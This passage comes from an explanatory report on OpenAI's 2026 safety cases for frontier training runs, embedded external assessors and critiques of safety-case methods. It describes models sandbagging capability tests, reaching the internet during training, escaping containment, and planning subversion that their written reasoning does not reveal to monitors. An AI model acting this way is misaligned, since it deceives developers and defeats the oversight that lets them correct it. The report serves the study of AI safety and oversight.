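The third part, investigating misalignment incidents, matters because an incident can disprove a premise of the safety case. Suppose one premise is that models in training cannot reach the internet, and then a model does. Closing the route it used does not rule out other routes. The company still has to find out why the model used that route, whether other models would, and whether monitoring caught it as early as assumed in the safety case. Replaying the situation may not answer any of these questions.

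### How a safety case differs from a Safeguards Report

The Safeguards Report of 2025 is also a structured document about risk, but OpenAI designed it mainly for decisions about deployment.

| | Safeguards Report (2025) | Safety case for training (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI requires it | Before deploying a model rated High; safeguards during development are compulsory only at Critical | Proposed for any frontier reinforcement learning run, before the run continues |
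| What it covers | Routes from a dangerous capability to severe harm in a planned deployment | Safeguards, working practices and misalignment incidents in training |
| Whether the model may resist oversight | It must consider a misaligned model, but can rely on evidence of alignment alone | Misalignment incidents have their own part, and OpenAI tests containment with its own models as attackers |
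| Who reviews it | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises the leadership | OpenAI, with some documentation open to an outside assessor |
| What OpenAI publishes | A summary for major deployments, but not necessarily the report | General guidelines so far; outside assessors may publish some findings |

The change in timing does the most to address sandbagging. Whether OpenAI must write a Safeguards Report depends on the model's capability rating, which a model could lower by deliberately failing tests. The requirement for a safety case depends instead on the kind of work OpenAI is doing, so a model cannot avoid it this way, provided OpenAI decides which runs count as "frontier" by their scale or method rather than by the model's scores.

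The weakest arguments in the 2025 framework, which rely on a model's good values, are also harder to make during training. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training, so a company has to rely more on restricting and monitoring them, the safeguards that control-style reasoning favours. OpenAI still uses alignment as a safeguard during training, and since August it has applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of the process.

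SAG's part in this is less clear, because version 2 defines the group's role largely around capability thresholds and deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case for any training run, including the runs it restarted on 1 October. Outsiders know what topics a case should cover, but they cannot judge whether a particular argument was strong enough.

### Research, internal use and release

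By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of a wider set of rules. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. For internal use, it tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour, because staff need the model to work on real systems and so cannot fully isolate it. At release, the safeguards must also address misuse by customers, and misaligned behaviour at a much larger scale.

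The review before internal use fills a gap in the 2025 text, whose disputed cybersecurity row covered only "large-scale" internal deployment. A review at every transition applies regardless of scale. It does not solve evaluation awareness, so OpenAI still needs the monitoring that follows.

OpenAI can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

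The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, so they exclude the time taken to identify the misbehaviour and confirm it. If OpenAI's August targets for raising an alert and ruling out a false alarm still apply, those two steps could take an hour. The halt would then account for about 1% of the delay, and making it faster would achieve little. The automatic stop for internet access removes the half hour of human deliberation, but it works only if the monitor detects the connection.

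### Outside assessors inside the company

Until recently, outside organisations mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testers cannot check these by questioning the model. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

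Sam Altman had pledged this on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. The assessments focus on training and internal use, and OpenAI says they complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

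| Assessor | Scope | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and alignment, by analysing model internals | Its researchers work with OpenAI's, using Goodfire's own platform |
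| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures its monitors may have missed | Samples of saved versions, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documentation |

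Apollo's assessment is the closest to the two scheming-related Research Categories. Its team of six will spend four months examining the claims that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without revealing it in its written reasoning, a clean record may mean only that nobody saw the attempts. OpenAI's sandbagging tests of Astra already cast doubt on the fourth claim. The first claim is useful because Apollo can investigate it partly from the training data and the rewards, without taking the model's behaviour at face value.

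METR can set its own priorities within the training run and access that OpenAI has agreed to. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. That makes it less valuable as an independent check, but it may still help OpenAI find faults in a training run.

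#### What the assessors may publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can report something it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the agreement.

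Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions, but it accepted a stricter limit. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. These models otherwise get the least outside scrutiny. A model in training is also internal until OpenAI releases it, so the restriction covers much of what a training safety case is about. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so it will be able to act on results that the public cannot see.

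OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce takes no payment for it. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. In its announcement, it describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the voluntary nature of the work, but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling commitments it made under a separate White House accord. Mowshowitz considers this plausible but objects that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The terms published so far support his conclusion, although OpenAI could still meet the pledge by widening access after the pilot.

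Access alone will not make the assessments effective. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the agreement, warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Transluce can take disagreements about its working conditions to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but this does not give it the right to stop a training run.

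### Whether safety cases can carry this weight

The main objection from safety-case research is that AI developers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares research on frontier AI safety cases with practice in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers in such industries begin the safety case when development starts, use it to inform the design, and revise it until they retire the system.

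Frontier AI researchers have mostly studied whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues think that is too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because nothing went wrong in the tests. They also criticise safety cases that attach evidence to a claim without an argument connecting the two.

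For example, a company might claim that a model in training cannot escape its container, citing as evidence that red-team agents failed to escape in 1,000 attempts. This result supports the claim only if the agents were at least as capable as the model will be, tried as hard to escape as the model might, and faced the same container. Without an argument for those three assumptions, a reviewer cannot tell how strongly the result supports the claim.

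Feakins and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, six months before OpenAI's proposal. The proposal addresses part of their criticism by moving the safety argument into development. But it covers frontier reinforcement learning, which comes after the model's design and initial training data have shaped its capabilities. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as one for initial training alone, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. OpenAI's division into research, internal use and release could have the same weakness unless reviewers carry evidence and unresolved doubts from one stage to the next.

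OpenAI concedes that it will be difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. An engineer can often reason from how a known material behaves, whereas a developer training a new model may not know what abilities it will have until the run ends.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that applying the usual steps of safety assurance to a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. Long studies safety assurance at the University of York, where Feakins and colleagues also work. An assurance engineer first draws a boundary around the system, then specifies the conditions in which it will operate, and usually concentrates on harm from intended use. The September incident is a simple example of the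 problem. If the boundary encloses the training environment and the operating conditions exclude the internet, a model that reaches the internet has left the conditions for which the safety argument was valid.

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to use established methods more faithfully, while Long doubts that the methods will work until the science improves. Even if Long is right, a developer can act on Feakins and colleagues' criticism now by starting the argument earlier and stating its assumptions.

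Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to letting safety cases set the pace of development through a scheme in which outside auditors can stop a company if they find its case for deploying a model unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He would prefer regulation that slows AI development now, while researchers build a science of risk assessment.

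Westover's criticism that such schemes cover only deployment applies less to OpenAI's proposal, which covers training. His concern about pressure applies more, because an outside auditor could halt the work under his hypothetical scheme, while the published terms of OpenAI's pilot don't give an assessor that power. A weak safety case can still be useful if it makes a company write down assumptions that an incident may later disprove, but it becomes harmful if the company treats the completed document as proof of safety.

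### Version 2 remains in force

By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published the revision of the Preparedness Framework that it promised in August. The announcements listed on its *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include an updated Model Spec and a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, but no new framework. The April 2025 version, under which OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, therefore still stands.

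The Research Categories have not changed either, and still have no thresholds. OpenAI also has not changed the ambiguous cybersecurity row that it promised in February to clarify.

The new rules for training supplement the Preparedness Framework without amending it. OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices, which could become part of version 3 or a separate document. For now, its most detailed responses to a model that works against oversight are in posts and procedures written since August, while the policy that assigns SAG its duties was written before any OpenAI model had broken out of a test.
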